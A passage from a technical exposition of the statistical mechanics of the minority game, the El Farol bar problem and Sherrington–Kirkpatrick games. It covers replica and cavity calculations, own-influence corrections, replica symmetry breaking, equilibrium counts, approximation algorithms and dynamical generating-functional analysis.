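With S tables instead of two, a player has S usage frequencies that add up to 1. A table drops out of use if it falls too far behind the others, so players can be frozen to different degrees. The slope of H must be zero for every table in use, apart from the constraint on each player's frequencies. This gives P + N independent conditions. At the critical point, the total number of tables in use equals the number of conditions, so the average player uses 1 + α_c tables.

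Marsili and colleagues found numerically that α_c increases by about 1/2 for each extra table and suspected that this might be exact. Shayeghi and Coolen's values show that it is only close:

| Tables per player | α_c, half-step rule | α_c, Shayeghi and Coolen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 0.837 | 0.824 |
| 4 | 1.337 | 1.324 |
| 5 | 1.837 | 1.822 |

For three tables, the formulas imply that at the transition about 32% of the players use one table, 54% use two and 14% use all three. Above the transition, simulations with 4,097 players matched the predicted shares for three, four and five tables.

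More tables can hurt everyone because they raise α_c. At α = 1, giving each player a third table lowers σ²/N slightly, from 0.346 to 0.290, because the game stays above the new transition at 0.824. At α = 0.5, the game with two tables is above its transition, and σ²/N is 0.167. Since H is still positive, any single player would benefit from another table that exploits the remaining pattern. But if all players receive a third table, the game falls below the new transition. The formulas then give σ²/N of about 0.55, more than three times as much, even for slow learners who start without a preference, and players who react sharply do worse.

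Below the transition the players have no pattern left to exploit and so no reason to settle on one table, and the noise from their switching causes the extra waste. As S grows at fixed α, their advantage over coin tossing shrinks like 1/S. Marsili and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible use of a shared resource ruins it for everybody. Here the shared resource is the predictability of the crowd, which the players use up.

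### The El Farol phase diagram

In the El Farol bar, the capacity L need not be half the number of customers. Let ℓ = L/N be the share of customers who fit, and let each entry of a table be "go" with probability ā. If ā differs from ℓ by a fixed amount, say 0.5 instead of 0.6, then in a very large crowd the bar is too empty on every signal. Each customer simply uses the table that recommends going more often, and nothing else happens. The interesting cases have a small bias, which Challet and colleagues write as

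$$\bar a = \ell + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\ell(1-\ell)}{P}} .$$

The number γ measures the bias on the scale of the random differences between signals. The calculation goes through as before, with one extra term:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\zeta^2} = 1+Q(\zeta)+\frac{2\gamma^2}{\alpha}, \qquad H = N\,\frac{\ell(1-\ell)}{2}\;\frac{1+Q+2\gamma^2/\alpha}{(1+\chi)^2}.$$

Q and χ depend on ζ and α in the same way as in the minority game. The paper prints the prefactor as the square root of ℓ(1 − ℓ), divided by 2, both here and in the formula for σ², but this can't be right. An entry that is 1 with probability ℓ and 0 otherwise has variance ℓ(1 − ℓ), and the variances of independent entries add. With many signals, the players choose almost at random, so the variance of attendance for 100 customers and 60 seats must be 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24, which the formula above gives. The printed prefactor gives 49, but the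 variance of 100 independent choices can't exceed 25. The prefactor is probably a misprint, since the paper's theoretical curves for H agree with its simulations.

Without bias, the equations for ζ, Q and χ are those of the minority game, so capacity changes only the scale of the waste. With 100 customers, 60 seats, a memory of six weeks and two tables each that recommend going 60% of the time, α = 0.64 and σ² = 24 × 0.223 = 5.3, so attendance typically differs from 60 by 2.3 people. If everyone went independently with probability 0.6, the typical difference would be 4.9. In Zambrano's rerun of Arthur's original program, whose customers used forecasting rules instead of random tables, the standard deviation of attendance was 12.8.

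A bias of either sign lowers the critical point:

| Bias γ | Critical α |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.337 |
| 0.3 | 0.238 |
| 0.5 | 0.069 |
| 0.564 (1/√π) or more | 0 |

These points enclose a region of small α and small γ in the (α, γ) plane. Inside it, H is zero, so average attendance equals the capacity on every signal, even though the tables on their own would send too many or too few people. Outside it, the customers cannot fully correct this bias, and average attendance misses the capacity if γ is not zero.

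The region explains why, in the simulations with 60 seats and tables that recommend going half the time, average attendance stayed close to 60 over a range of customer numbers that shrank with longer memories. Changing the number of customers changes both α and γ. The formulas put the game inside the region for these numbers of customers:

| Memory | Signals | Numbers of customers inside the region |
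|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4 | about 96 to 162 |
| 3 weeks | 8 | about 103 to 146 |
| 5 weeks | 32 | about 116 to 126 |
| 6 weeks | 64 | none |

With a six-week memory, the game stays outside the region for any number of customers. Average attendance is then 60 only when there are 120 customers, the number at which the tables are unbiased.

Well inside the region, average attendance is right, but the crowding cycle makes it swing widely from week to week. Challet and colleagues found that customers who learn can do worse there than customers who choose at random. With a two-week memory, waste is at a local maximum when the tables are exactly unbiased, and a small bias in either direction reduces it. With a six-week memory there is no crowding, and waste is lowest without bias. Customers coordinate best near the boundary of the region, so an intermediate memory length works best for a given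 crowd.

All of this assumes that signals are random and equally likely. In the minority game, replacing these random signals with the true record of past results makes little difference. The players who still mix make attendance fluctuate about as much as its average varies between signals. Either side can therefore win after almost any record, so all records keep occurring.

In a biased bar, the true record does matter. If attendance is usually below capacity, a record of several quiet weeks in a row comes up much more often than the others. The customers then effectively face fewer signals and can learn how to respond to the common ones. In the extreme case, one record repeats forever. If the tables recommend going half the time, a quarter of the customers then always go, a quarter always stay at home and half can choose. They can fill 60 seats exactly if there are between 80 and 240 customers,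 a much wider range than random signals allow. In simulations with true records, average attendance moves away from 60 when the number of customers leaves the range for random signals, then back towards 60 as the number approaches 80 or 240.

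## The cavity method and a player's own effect on the total

The replica calculation reduced the minority game to a problem about one player, with a penalty of m²/(2(1+χ)) for a mean choice m. The cavity method leads to the same problem by tracking how one player affects the others and how their responses affect that player in turn, so it also explains where the penalty comes from.

### Removing a player and putting them back

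In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, slow learners settle at m_i = tanh(h_i/λ), where h_i = Σ_j J_ij m_j. When Γ ≠ 0, h_i includes feedback from player i's own choice, so it does not simply follow a Gaussian distribution.

The cavity method avoids this problem by removing one player, player 0, and letting the rest settle. Their actions then don't depend on player 0's couplings. The sum h = Σ_j J_0j m_j that player 0 would face on joining has N independent terms of size 1/√N, so it follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance equal to the average of m_j² over the other players.

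Now put player 0 back with mean choice m₀. The feedback through all the others then adds Γχm₀ to player 0's sum. Suppose there are 10,000 players, Γ = 1, χ = 0.5 and m₀ = 1. A typical push on another player is 0.01, that player's response is 0.005, and the part that comes back is 0.00005. Since J_0j = J_j0, all the returning parts have the same sign, and together they come to 0.5, which is comparable to h itself. Player 0 therefore settles at

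$$m_0 = \tanh\!\left(\frac{h + \Gamma\chi m_0}{\lambda}\right).$$

The other players also respond to each other's small movements, but these further effects have random signs and cancel.

Physicists call Γχm₀ the Onsager reaction term. In a magnet, the other spins respond to the current value of spin 0, and their response lowers the energy by the same amount whether that spin is +1 or −1. The response therefore favours neither value, and the average spin is tanh(h/T), without the reaction term. Slow learners, by contrast, respond only to player 0's average choice, so the reaction is a steady payoff that player 0 learns to exploit.

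### Recovering the one-player equation

In the minority game the couplings are not independent, so it is easier to follow the attendance on each signal. Without player 0, the others settle at some average attendance A^μ on signal μ. Table + would then earn player 0 more than table − by

$$h = -\frac{2}{P}\sum_\mu \xi_0^\mu A^\mu$$

per round. Player 0's tables have nothing to do with the A^μ, so h is again a sum of many small independent terms. It follows a bell curve with variance 2H/P. With 10,000 players and α = 1, a typical A^μ is about 38, each nonzero term is about 0.008, and h is typically about 0.54.

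When player 0 joins, attendance on signal μ changes by ξ₀^μ m. If nobody else reacted, this would reduce table +'s advantage by m, because the tables differ on half of the signals. But the others do react. Suppose attendance on one signal ends up higher by y. This changes the advantage of player j's table + by −2ξ_j^μ y/P. If mean choices move on average by r for each point of extra advantage, player j's response changes attendance by −2r(ξ_j^μ)² y/P. Each response is of order 1/N, but the square makes them all negative. About N/2 players have tables that differ on this signal, so together they change attendance by −(r/α)y. An initial change x therefore shrinks to

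$$y = \frac{x}{1+\chi}, \qquad \chi = \frac{r}{\alpha}.$$

Table +'s advantage in the scores is then h − m/(1+χ). If |h| is below 1/(1+χ), the player settles at m = (1+χ)h, where this advantage is zero. Otherwise the player always uses one table. This is the one-player problem from the replica calculation, in which the penalty is the player's own effect on the total, reduced by the other players' reactions.

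The remaining equations follow in the same way. Frozen players don't respond to a small push and the others respond by 1 + χ, so r = (1 − φ)(1 + χ), which gives χ = (1 − φ)/(α − (1 − φ)) as before. To find H, we remove a signal instead of a player. When we put it back, the players have not yet adapted to it, and attendance on it has variance N(1 + Q)/2. Their adaptation then divides the attendance by 1 + χ, which gives the earlier formula for H.

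| | Replica method | Cavity method |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | the minimum of H | the resting condition of each player |
| Unproved steps | n goes to zero; all copies are alike | one more player changes the rest only slightly; other effects cancel |
| Breaks down when | copies settle in different valleys | χ is infinite, or a newcomer can tip the others into another valley |
| Needs an energy function | yes | no |

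Heimel and De Martino, in *Broken ergodicity and memory in the minority game*, derive the same one-player equation in a third way, by following the scores through time. They must assume that the game settles into a steady state, that χ is finite and that the effects of early disturbances die out. None of the three methods gives the volatility without a further approximation. Galla and Sherrington, in *Stationary states of a spherical Minority Game with ergodicity breaking*, calculate it exactly, but only for a simplified game in which players use weighted mixtures of their two tables and a constraint applies to the weights of all players together.

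### Correcting for one's own effect

A player's own effect on attendance makes the scores understate the value of the table in use. Without this effect, according to *Minority Games* (2008), no player would keep switching tables in the long run. Marsili and colleagues let players correct for it by adding κ/P to the score of the table they have just used. The own-effect weight κ is 0 in the original minority game and 1 for a full correction.

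An exact correction would require players to know the attendance and subtract their own action from it. De Martino and Marsili point out that players can't do this if they see only which side won. The bonus doesn't require them to know the attendance, and it has the same effect on average because a player's two random tables agree about as often as they disagree.

The bonus adds κm to table +'s advantage, which becomes h − m/(1+χ) + κm. The threshold for freezing falls to 1/(1+χ) − κ, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. Learning now lowers

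$$H_\kappa = H + \kappa \sum_i J_{ii}(1-m_i^2) = (1-\kappa)H + \kappa\sigma^2 .$$

A single player benefits from a larger κ even if nobody else changes. Suppose that, given what the others do, table + really earns 0.4 points more per round than table −. At κ = 0 the player uses table + 70% of the time and earns 0.08 more than by tossing a coin. At κ = 0.5 these figures rise to 90% and 0.16. From κ = 0.6 the player always uses table + and earns 0.20 more. Marsili and colleagues show that, with the others' behaviour fixed, the payoff never falls as κ rises to 1. Above 1 the player sticks to one table, but it may be the one that earns less.

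### A sudden drop and a gradual one

Marsili and colleagues simulated the game with different values of κ at α ≈ 0.079 and α ≈ 0.63, which correspond to 8 and 64 signals for 101 players. At α ≈ 0.63, above the transition, the waste σ²/N changed smoothly with κ. At α ≈ 0.079 it jumped down at κ = 0. Direct numerical minimisation of H_κ gave nearly the same results for κ between about −0.2 and 0.5. They attribute the discrepancies outside this range to the small number of players.

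At α = 0.079, the formulas give slow learners without initial preferences a waste per player of σ²/N ≈ 0.46 at κ = 0. De Martino and Marsili calculate in *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game* that, for any κ above zero, the minimum of H_κ has zero waste per player in the limit of many players. If players react sharply to their scores, the crowding cycle makes the waste at κ = 0 much greater, and Marsili and colleagues report that the jump can then span several orders of magnitude.

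The jump occurs because, below the transition, H has a flat region where it equals its minimum, zero. The waste in this region is ½Σ(1 − m_i²), which depends on how much the players switch. At κ = 0 learning does not favour any point in the region over another. Any positive κ, however small, favours the points with the least switching, and the players move to them. A negative κ favours those with the most switching. The minimum value of H_κ therefore changes continuously with κ, but its location jumps at κ = 0.

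Two players and one signal are enough to show this. Each player's tables are just the two actions, so H = (m₁ + m₂)², and the floor is the line m₂ = −m₁. At one point on it both players toss coins and the waste is 2, while at either end they always choose opposite actions and the waste is 0. On the floor, with a suitable unit of time, learning follows

$$\frac{dm_1}{d\tau} = \kappa\, m_1(1-m_1^2).$$

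At κ = 0 the players' preferences don't change, but for any κ > 0 a slight preference grows until the players always differ. Going from m₁ = 0.1 to 0.99 takes a time of 4.2/κ, which is 42 at κ = 0.1 and 4,200 at κ = 0.001. De Martino and Marsili's review reports the same contrast for any number of players with one signal. At κ = 0 the waste is proportional to N, or to N² if the players react too sharply, and for any κ > 0 it is 0 or 1.

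Above the transition, H has a single minimum and curves upwards around it, so a small tilt moves the minimum only a little. The valley remains a single one until κ reaches a limit that depends on α. De Martino and Marsili's review gives the condition for this limit as 1 − φ = α(1 − √κ)², and Heimel and De Martino find that Q ≈ 0.772 everywhere along it, the same value as at the transition without κ. The limit is therefore

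$$\kappa = \left(1-\sqrt{0.3374/\alpha}\right)^2 .$$

The formulas then give the following waste, assuming that players switch tables independently:

| α | σ²/N at κ = 0 | Limit of κ | σ²/N at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.219 | 0.07 | 0.178 |
| 1 | 0.346 | 0.18 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 0.554 | 0.35 | 0.422 |
| 5 | 0.788 | 0.55 | 0.600 |

These figures are most reliable for players who react weakly to their scores. Marsili and Challet expect the resting state to depend on the sharpness β when κ is not zero and some players still switch.

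At κ = 0, replacing random signals with the true record of past winners makes little difference, but at κ = 1 it matters a lot. Each player ends up using a single table, so the same record always leads to the same next winner, and the sequence of records soon repeats. Marsili and colleagues found that the cycle's length grows only like √P. The players therefore face far fewer signals than P, so in a large game the effective α and the waste per player both tend to zero.

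### Can one player in a million matter?

Even in a large game, it matters whether players account for their own effect on attendance. With a million players and α = 1, attendance typically deviates from zero by about 590, and one player contributes 1. That contribution seems negligible, and economists usually assume for the same reason that people in a large market take the price as given.

One player's effect on any single round is negligible, but it matters when the player compares two tables. That comparison averages over a million signals, so the other players' contributions mostly cancel, while the player's own does not. The others leave a typical difference of about 0.54 points per round between the two tables. The player's own effect is 1 point if the player always uses the same table, or 0.43 after the others have reacted. If α is fixed, neither the difference left by the others nor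 the player's own effect shrinks as the number of players grows.

Each player still has little at stake. At κ = 0, a player in a large game gains at most 1/8 of a point per round by changing alone to always using the better table. At α = 0.079, the whole crowd could save about 0.46 points per player, because everyone's small corrections together remove most of the switching.

This is consistent with the theorems that support the economists' assumption. Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017), in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*, study games in which each player's cost depends on their own choice and the average choice. They compare Nash equilibria with Wardrop equilibria, in which nobody can gain by switching if the average is taken as given. The resting states at κ = 0 are Wardrop equilibria. Under certain conditions, the two kinds of equilibrium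 get closer as the population grows.

If we divide the minority game's payoffs by N, so that they depend on average attendance, one player's effect shrinks like 1/N. The player can then gain at most 1/(8N) by switching, so the resting state is very nearly a Nash equilibrium in terms of payoffs. But the difference between the player's two tables also shrinks like 1/N, so the player's own effect can still change their choice. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) shows that choices converge if the game is strongly monotone, meaning roughly that any shift in choices changes incentives proportionately in the opposite direction. The flat floor violates this condition because players can move along it without changing anyone's incentives.

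The objection is stronger when applied to time. A player's own effect becomes visible only after about as many rounds as there are signals, and even later when κ is small. At one round per week, a million signals would take about 19,000 years. The result therefore describes where a large crowd would eventually settle, which a real crowd may never reach.

### Players with different κ

All the players so far had the same κ. In *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games*, Galla and De Martino (2007) let κ vary from player to player. A share q of the players has κ = 0, and each of the others has a κ drawn at random between −1 and 0. Players with a negative κ penalise the table they have just used, so they switch tables more often.

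The cavity argument extends easily to this case. The distribution of h doesn't depend on a player's own κ, so it is the same for everyone, and only the freezing threshold differs. At the transition χ becomes infinite, and players with a negative κ choose between their tables almost at random. They no longer help to cancel the average attendance, so only the players with κ = 0 can cancel it. The transition occurs when the number of unfrozen players with κ = 0 equals the number of signals.

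Any positive share of κ = 0 players is therefore enough to make H zero at small α. If every κ is negative, H stays positive at every α. The critical α depends on the share of κ = 0 players. Solving the equations gives 0.337 if everyone has κ = 0, about 0.109 if half the players do, and about 0.006 if a tenth do. Galla and De Martino find that simulations agree with the theory, but warn that finite-size effects may distort the results below α ≈ 0.02. They find similarly that in bars whose customers have different comfort levels, average attendance can match the mean comfort level on every signal only if a positive share of customers have the same comfort level.

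They leave out positive values of κ. If a positive share of the players has κ > 0, the game appears to develop several valleys before χ can become infinite, and their equations no longer apply. We therefore can't use their results to work out how many players would have to allow for their own influence to stop the crowding when most players ignore theirs.

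## Many separate equilibria and replica symmetry breaking

Both derivations of the one-player problem assume that the game settles into a single equilibrium. Once players account for enough of their own influence, the game has many equilibria, and two runs of the same game can end in different ones. Replica theory describes this by comparing the runs.

### Overlaps between copies of one game

Two copies of a 1,000-player game have the same tables or couplings, and each settles independently into a low-energy state. If 900 players make the same choice in both copies and 100 make opposite choices, the overlap is (900 − 100)/1,000 = 0.8. The game is replica-symmetric if almost every pair of such copies has the same overlap in the limit of many players. Under replica symmetry breaking, the overlap varies from pair to pair, however large the game is.

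A game can have several equilibria without replica symmetry breaking. In the crowd with a uniform coupling at J₀/λ = 1.5, the mean choice is 0.86 for everyone or −0.86 for everyone, so overlaps are either 0.74 or −0.74. These two equilibria are mirror images, and a tiny shared preference for +1 leaves only one of them with the lowest energy. In the minority game with κ = 0 and few signals, the resting states form one connected region of minimum energy, and nearly all pairs of copies spread evenly over it have the same overlap.

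The symmetry can hold even when the states split into a huge number of separate groups. Auffinger, El Alaoui and Sellke (2025), in *On the Discontinuous Breaking of Replica Symmetry and Shattering*, prove that spin glasses in which the symmetry breaks abruptly on cooling first pass through a "shattered" phase. In this phase the typical states form exponentially many distant groups, but each group has such a small share of the probability that two copies practically never land in the same one, so their overlap is always the same. The symmetry breaks only when a few groups each have a sizeable share.

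### Testing the symmetric solution

To test whether copies of the minority game end up alike, let the mean choices in two copies differ by small random amounts with mean square d. These differences change how much better table + is for each player by a random amount with mean square d/(α(1 + χ)²). Frozen players don't react. The others change their mean choice by (1 + χ)/(1 − κ(1 + χ)) per unit, so one round of adjustment turns d into Rd, where

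$$R = \frac{1-\varphi}{\alpha\,[\,1-\kappa(1+\chi)\,]^2}.$$

Differences between the copies die out if R is below 1, making the symmetric solution stable, and grow if R is above 1. Physicists call the boundary R = 1 the de Almeida–Thouless line, after the pair who derived it for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick magnet in 1978.

At α = 1, R rises from 0.57 at κ = 0 to 0.76 at κ = 0.1 and reaches 1 at κ = 0.176, where the symmetry breaks. Over this range the susceptibility χ rises only from 1.33 to 1.39, so a push in one direction still has a modest total effect at that point. Random differences with mixed signs grow there, but they cancel out in χ because it is an average.

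De Martino and Marsili derived the test by perturbing the overlaps in the replica free energy. Their printed condition is α[1 − κ(1 + χ)]² = 1, but the right-hand side should be 1 − φ, the share of players who still mix. The average in their appendix gives 1 − φ, in agreement with their later review. The printed condition would put the boundary at α = 1 for very small κ, whereas the corrected boundary starts at the ordinary transition, α = 0.3374. The corrected boundary approaches κ = 1 only as α goes to infinity, so the symmetric solution is wrong at every α for players who allow fully for their own influence (κ = 1).

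The entropy gives a separate check at κ = 1. Every player then uses a single table, so the number of best states can't be less than one. For α above 1/π, the symmetric solution gives the logarithm of this number, per player, as

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi\alpha}}+\ln\!\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi\alpha}}\Big)\right],$$

which is always negative. At α = 1 it is −0.133, or about two millionths of a state for 100 players. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's formula of 1975 failed in the same way.

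### The minority game's Nash equilibria

De Martino and Marsili also counted the equilibria at κ = 1. They averaged, over all possible tables, the number of combinations in which nobody gains by switching. It grows like e^(ΣN), with

$$\Sigma = \alpha y\Big(1-\frac y2\Big)-\frac\alpha2\ln\frac{1+y}{1-y}+\ln(1+\operatorname{erf}w),\qquad w=\frac y2\sqrt{\alpha\,\frac{1+y}{1-y}},$$

where y solves √π αy²(1 + erf w) = 2w e^(−w²). (The paper's version of this last equation lacks the √π.) Solving it gives:

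| α | Σ | Equilibria with 100 players, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 | 0.21 | 9 × 10⁸ |
| very large | 0.12 | 2 × 10⁵ |

Equilibria are most common when there are few signals. With a single signal and 100 players whose two tables are the two actions, every even split is an equilibrium, and 8% of all combinations are even splits. At very large α, the fixed part of the attendance acts like a random bias as strong as the couplings, and the number of equilibria matches that of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game with Γ = 0.5. De Martino and Marsili also listed all the equilibria of games with up to 20 players, and the counts agreed very well with the formula.

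To find the lowest waste among these equilibria, they used one-step replica symmetry breaking. Two copies in the same group have an overlap q₁, two copies in different groups have a smaller overlap q₀, and another parameter sets how often copies share a group. This gives seven equations instead of four. For κ above zero, the solution changes with α:

- Below α = 0.0901, which is about eleven players per signal, the waste per player is zero and everyone uses one table.
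- Above 0.0901, everyone still uses one table, but the waste is positive. Here q₁ = 1, so two copies in the same group are practically identical, and q₀ is the typical overlap between two different equilibria.
- Close to the boundary R = 1, some players still mix.

Only the third kind of solution depends on κ, so away from the boundary the lowest-waste states are the same whether players allow for a small part of their influence or all of it. The symmetric formula underestimates the waste. At κ = 1 it gives a waste per player of (1 − 1/√(πα))², which would already be zero at α = 0.318, or about three players per signal.

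The exact solution probably needs infinitely many steps of replica symmetry breaking, but the one-step curve already fits simulations closely. The simulated players stop at whichever equilibrium they reach, even if it isn't the best one, so the close fit suggests that they lose little in this game by missing the best.

### Payoffs in the reciprocal Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game

In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game with Γ = 1, the two players in each pair either both want to match or both want to differ. R is the average squared response of a player's mean choice to the sum h. When the forgetting rate λ is above 2, everyone chooses at random and the response χ satisfies χ = 1/(λ − χ), so R = χ² is about 0.15 at λ = 3 and rises to 1 at λ = 2. Below λ = 2, players develop preferences, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues note that replica symmetry is broken throughout this range.

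Mathematicians have now proved how replica symmetry breaks in the magnet. Auffinger, Chen and Zeng (2017), in *The SK model is Full-step Replica Symmetry Breaking at zero temperature*, showed that no finite number of steps of symmetry breaking is enough at zero temperature. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved that at every temperature below the critical one, the possible overlaps fill an interval from 0 to some maximum, and that two copies have this maximum overlap with a probability above 41%. Hong-Bin Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, used a proof constructed by ChatGPT 5.6 to extend the result to zero temperature, where the overlaps fill the whole range from 0 to 1.

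The zero-temperature result also describes the game's best outcomes. For any small margin, some pairs of arrangements within that margin of the best average payoff agree on about half of the players, and others agree on 75% or 99%.

Learners earn somewhat less than they would in these arrangements. In Garnier-Brun and colleagues' simulations, extrapolated to many players, those with a long memory who always take the better-scoring action earn about 1.40 each, compared with 1.526 at the optimum.

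| | Average payoff | Players earning less than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best arrangement | 1.526 | 0.3% |
| Learners with a long memory | 1.40 | 0.8% |
| Most pure equilibria | 1.01 | 5% |

The value 1.01 follows from the count of equilibria at Γ = 1. In most of these equilibria, payoffs follow a bell curve with mean x = 0.506 and standard deviation 1, cut off below zero, so the average payoff is 2x ≈ 1.01. Learners reach rare, better equilibria with payoffs about 8% below the optimum, whereas payoffs in most equilibria are about a third below it. The last column shows that in good outcomes, few players are nearly indifferent between their two actions.

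This result depends on players' memory of earlier rounds. If they react only to the last round, about half of them flip back and forth every round, and the average payoff drops sharply.

### Noise, starting points and small changes

A little randomness in the players' choices raises their average payoff. Garnier-Brun and colleagues explain that without it, players get stuck in equilibria that are easy to reach but have lower payoffs.

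Noise can move players out of a bad equilibrium, as in the game with two pairs of players and a coupling of 3 inside each pair and 1 between pairs. Each player earns 1 if the pairs choose opposite actions and 5 if all four choose alike. At λ = 1, a player who would earn 1 from the better action picks the worse one 12% of the time, while a player who would earn 5 does so only 0.0045% of the time. In either state, one such mistake leaves three players choosing one action and one choosing the other, and play can then go to either state, depending on who reacts first. Because mistakes are about 2,600 times as common in the bad state, the players spend most of their time in the good one. Too much noise removes this benefit. In the large Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, everyone chooses at random once λ reaches 2 and earns nothing on average.

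Noise also keeps any arrangement from lasting. Players stay near one arrangement for a long time and then move to an unrelated one. These stays get longer as the game goes on, which physicists call aging.

Even without noise, the winners depend on the starting point. Garnier-Brun and colleagues ran the same game from different initial preferences and correlated the players' final payoffs. The average correlation shrank with the number of players N like N^(−0.85), so it is about 50 times smaller with 10,000 players than with 100. In a large game, knowing who did well in one run is almost no help in predicting who will do well in the next. The copies used to define replica symmetry breaking behave differently because they are drawn from close to the optimum, where some pairs are very similar.

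A tiny change in the couplings has a similar effect, known as disorder chaos. By analogy with the magnet, Garnier-Brun and colleagues conjecture that a relative change of size ε reshuffles the payoffs once N is well above ε⁻³, which is 1,000 players for a 10% change and a million for a 1% change. *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* cites a theorem that, for any fixed correlation below 1 between the old and new couplings, the overlap between the old and new best arrangements tends to zero as N grows.

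Suppose the correlation between the old and new couplings is 0.99, which changes each coupling by about 14% of its typical size. The old best arrangement now yields 0.99 × 1.526 ≈ 1.51 on average, because the new part of the couplings is independent of it and adds nothing on average. A planner could therefore keep the old arrangement and lose about 1%, even though the new optimum looks completely different. Learners who were already at rest wouldn't have to start over either, since only about 0.8% of them would want to switch at first, although their switches could set off others.

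### Is the game unlearnable?

Garnier-Brun and colleagues call the game unlearnable. They argue that finding the optimum takes time exponential in N, that only an all-knowing planner with enormous computing power could find it, and that more sophisticated learning rules would not really help. In 2026, Bouchaud repeated the point about the planner.

Probably no fast algorithm finds the exact optimum, but nobody has proved this for typical couplings. Disorder chaos doesn't prove it, because a fast algorithm's output may also be sensitive to small changes in the couplings. The exact optimum is hardly worth finding, though, because the second-best arrangement is probably almost as good. *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* extrapolates, without proof, that the energies of the best and second-best arrangements differ by about N^(−3/2) per player, which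 is 0.00003 for 1,000 players.

Montanari's algorithm quickly finds nearly optimal arrangements, so the claim is wrong for them. It starts every player's tentative choice at 0 and moves it towards +1 or −1 in many small steps. In each step it multiplies the matrix of couplings by a list of numbers, one per player, computed from the previous steps, and subtracts a correction for the effect of reusing the same couplings. The results determine the next moves. The moves are uncorrelated, so when the average squared tentative choice reaches 0.3, the overlap between the tentative choices and the final arrangement is also about 0.3.

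The algorithm therefore passes through every overlap from 0 to 1, so Montanari had to assume that the overlaps of low-energy states leave no gap, which was unproved in 2018. Lopatto has since proved this at every temperature below the critical one, and Chen has proved the zero-temperature version that El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke used in a later algorithm, so the guarantee no longer depends on a conjecture. The 2026 approximation paper reduces the number of multiplications to about 1/ε for an arrangement within a fraction ε of the optimum. Its guarantee applies only to large games. For ε = 1%, N must exceed roughly 300,000 times an unspecified constant. The count of multiplications also excludes the work of computing Parisi's functions, which are the same for every large game of this kind.

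In principle, players could also run these algorithms themselves, without anyone knowing all the couplings. Multiplying the couplings by a list of mean choices gives each player's sum h_i, which players can estimate from their own payoffs by playing those mean choices for a while. The rest of Montanari's update uses only a player's own history and functions that everyone could look up in advance. But players would have to follow a common script in step with each other, and give up the payoffs they could earn in the meantime by following their scores.

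Once players reached a nearly optimal arrangement, they would have little reason to leave it. Selfish switching can only raise the total payoff at Γ = 1, so it would lead them to an equilibrium that is at least as good. Garnier-Brun and colleagues doubt that people would follow a planner's advice and warn that the average payoff falls steeply if some don't. If a share f of the players chose at random, the average would be multiplied by (1 − f)², and f = 4% would bring it down to what ordinary learners earn. But such players would be hurting themselves, so this is a problem of mistakes or distrust more than of incentives.

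The remaining conclusion is that players who simply follow their scores stop about 8% short of the optimum, and that nobody can tell in advance which of them will do well. The 8% comes from simulations of one family of learning rules, so another rule simple enough for people to use might close much of the gap. All of this also depends on reciprocity (J_ij = J_ji). Without it, a switch that helps one player can lower the total payoff, and players may never stop switching.

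## Games without an energy function: the effective single player

The replica method calculates the minimum of a function that learning lowers. When J_ij and J_ji differ, there is usually no such function. A substitute, such as the total squared difference between each player's mean choice m_i and tanh(h_i/λ), would be zero at every resting point. But learners do not descend it, so its minima would not show which resting point the players reach, or whether they ever stop moving. Instead, we can follow the learning through time.

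### Averaging over histories

For given couplings and starting scores, only one history of the game obeys the learning rule. If we give that history weight 1 and every other history weight 0, the weights add up to 1 whatever the couplings are.

When a sum always equals 1, we can average it directly, without the logarithm that made replicas necessary. Physicists call this approach generating functional analysis, because they multiply the weights by extra factors so that differentiating the sum generates averages such as the mean choice at a given time.

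The calculation resembles the replica one. The condition "obeys the rule" becomes an integral in which the couplings appear only to the first power in the exponent, so they are easy to average over. In the replica calculation, this average links different copies of the game through their overlaps. Here it links different times in one game, through two functions:

- C(t, t′) is the average over players of m_i(t)m_i(t′), which measures how much of the arrangement at time t′ survives at time t.
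- G(t, t′) is the average change in a player's mean choice at time t after a small, brief push at time t′.

For large N, one pair of functions C and G dominates, and what remains is N identical problems about a single player.

The cavity method gives the same result if we remove player 0 for the whole history of the game. The others' total effect on player 0 is then Gaussian at each time. When we put player 0 back, each past choice m₀(t′) slightly affects every other player, and their responses affect player 0 at later times t. In the static cavity argument we need only the final sum of these responses, but here we also need to know when each one arrives.

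### One player, random noise and an echo

Chan and Galla's units are convenient for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game. In these units, σ/√N is the typical size of the gain 2J_ij rather than of J_ij, so forgetting rates are half as large as before. With full reciprocity, for example, everyone chooses at random above λ = 1 instead of λ = 2.

Let y be β times the gap between a player's two scores, so that m = tanh(y/2), and let one unit of time be 1/β rounds. The effective single player obeys

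$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -\lambda\, y(t) + \Gamma\sigma^2\!\int_0^t G(t,t')\,m(t')\,dt' + \eta(t).$$

The term −λy represents forgetting. The integral is the effect of the player's own past choices, fed back through the other players. This feedback rewards the player for repeating past choices when Γ is positive and penalises repetition when Γ is negative. At Γ = 0 the returning effects cancel.

The noise η(t) is what the other players would have done anyway. It has mean zero, and its values at two times are correlated:

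$$\langle\eta(t)\,\eta(t')\rangle = \sigma^2 C(t,t') + \Delta^2, \qquad C(t,t') = \langle m(t)\,m(t')\rangle, \qquad G(t,t') = \frac{\delta\langle m(t)\rangle}{\delta\eta(t')} .$$

The angle brackets denote averages over many runs of the same single player with different noise. Δ is the typical size of the fixed biases that favor one action for a given player, and it is zero in the unbiased game. If everybody keeps their choices for a long time, C stays high and the noise hardly changes, so the player faces steady incentives, but if everybody keeps changing, the noise changes too.

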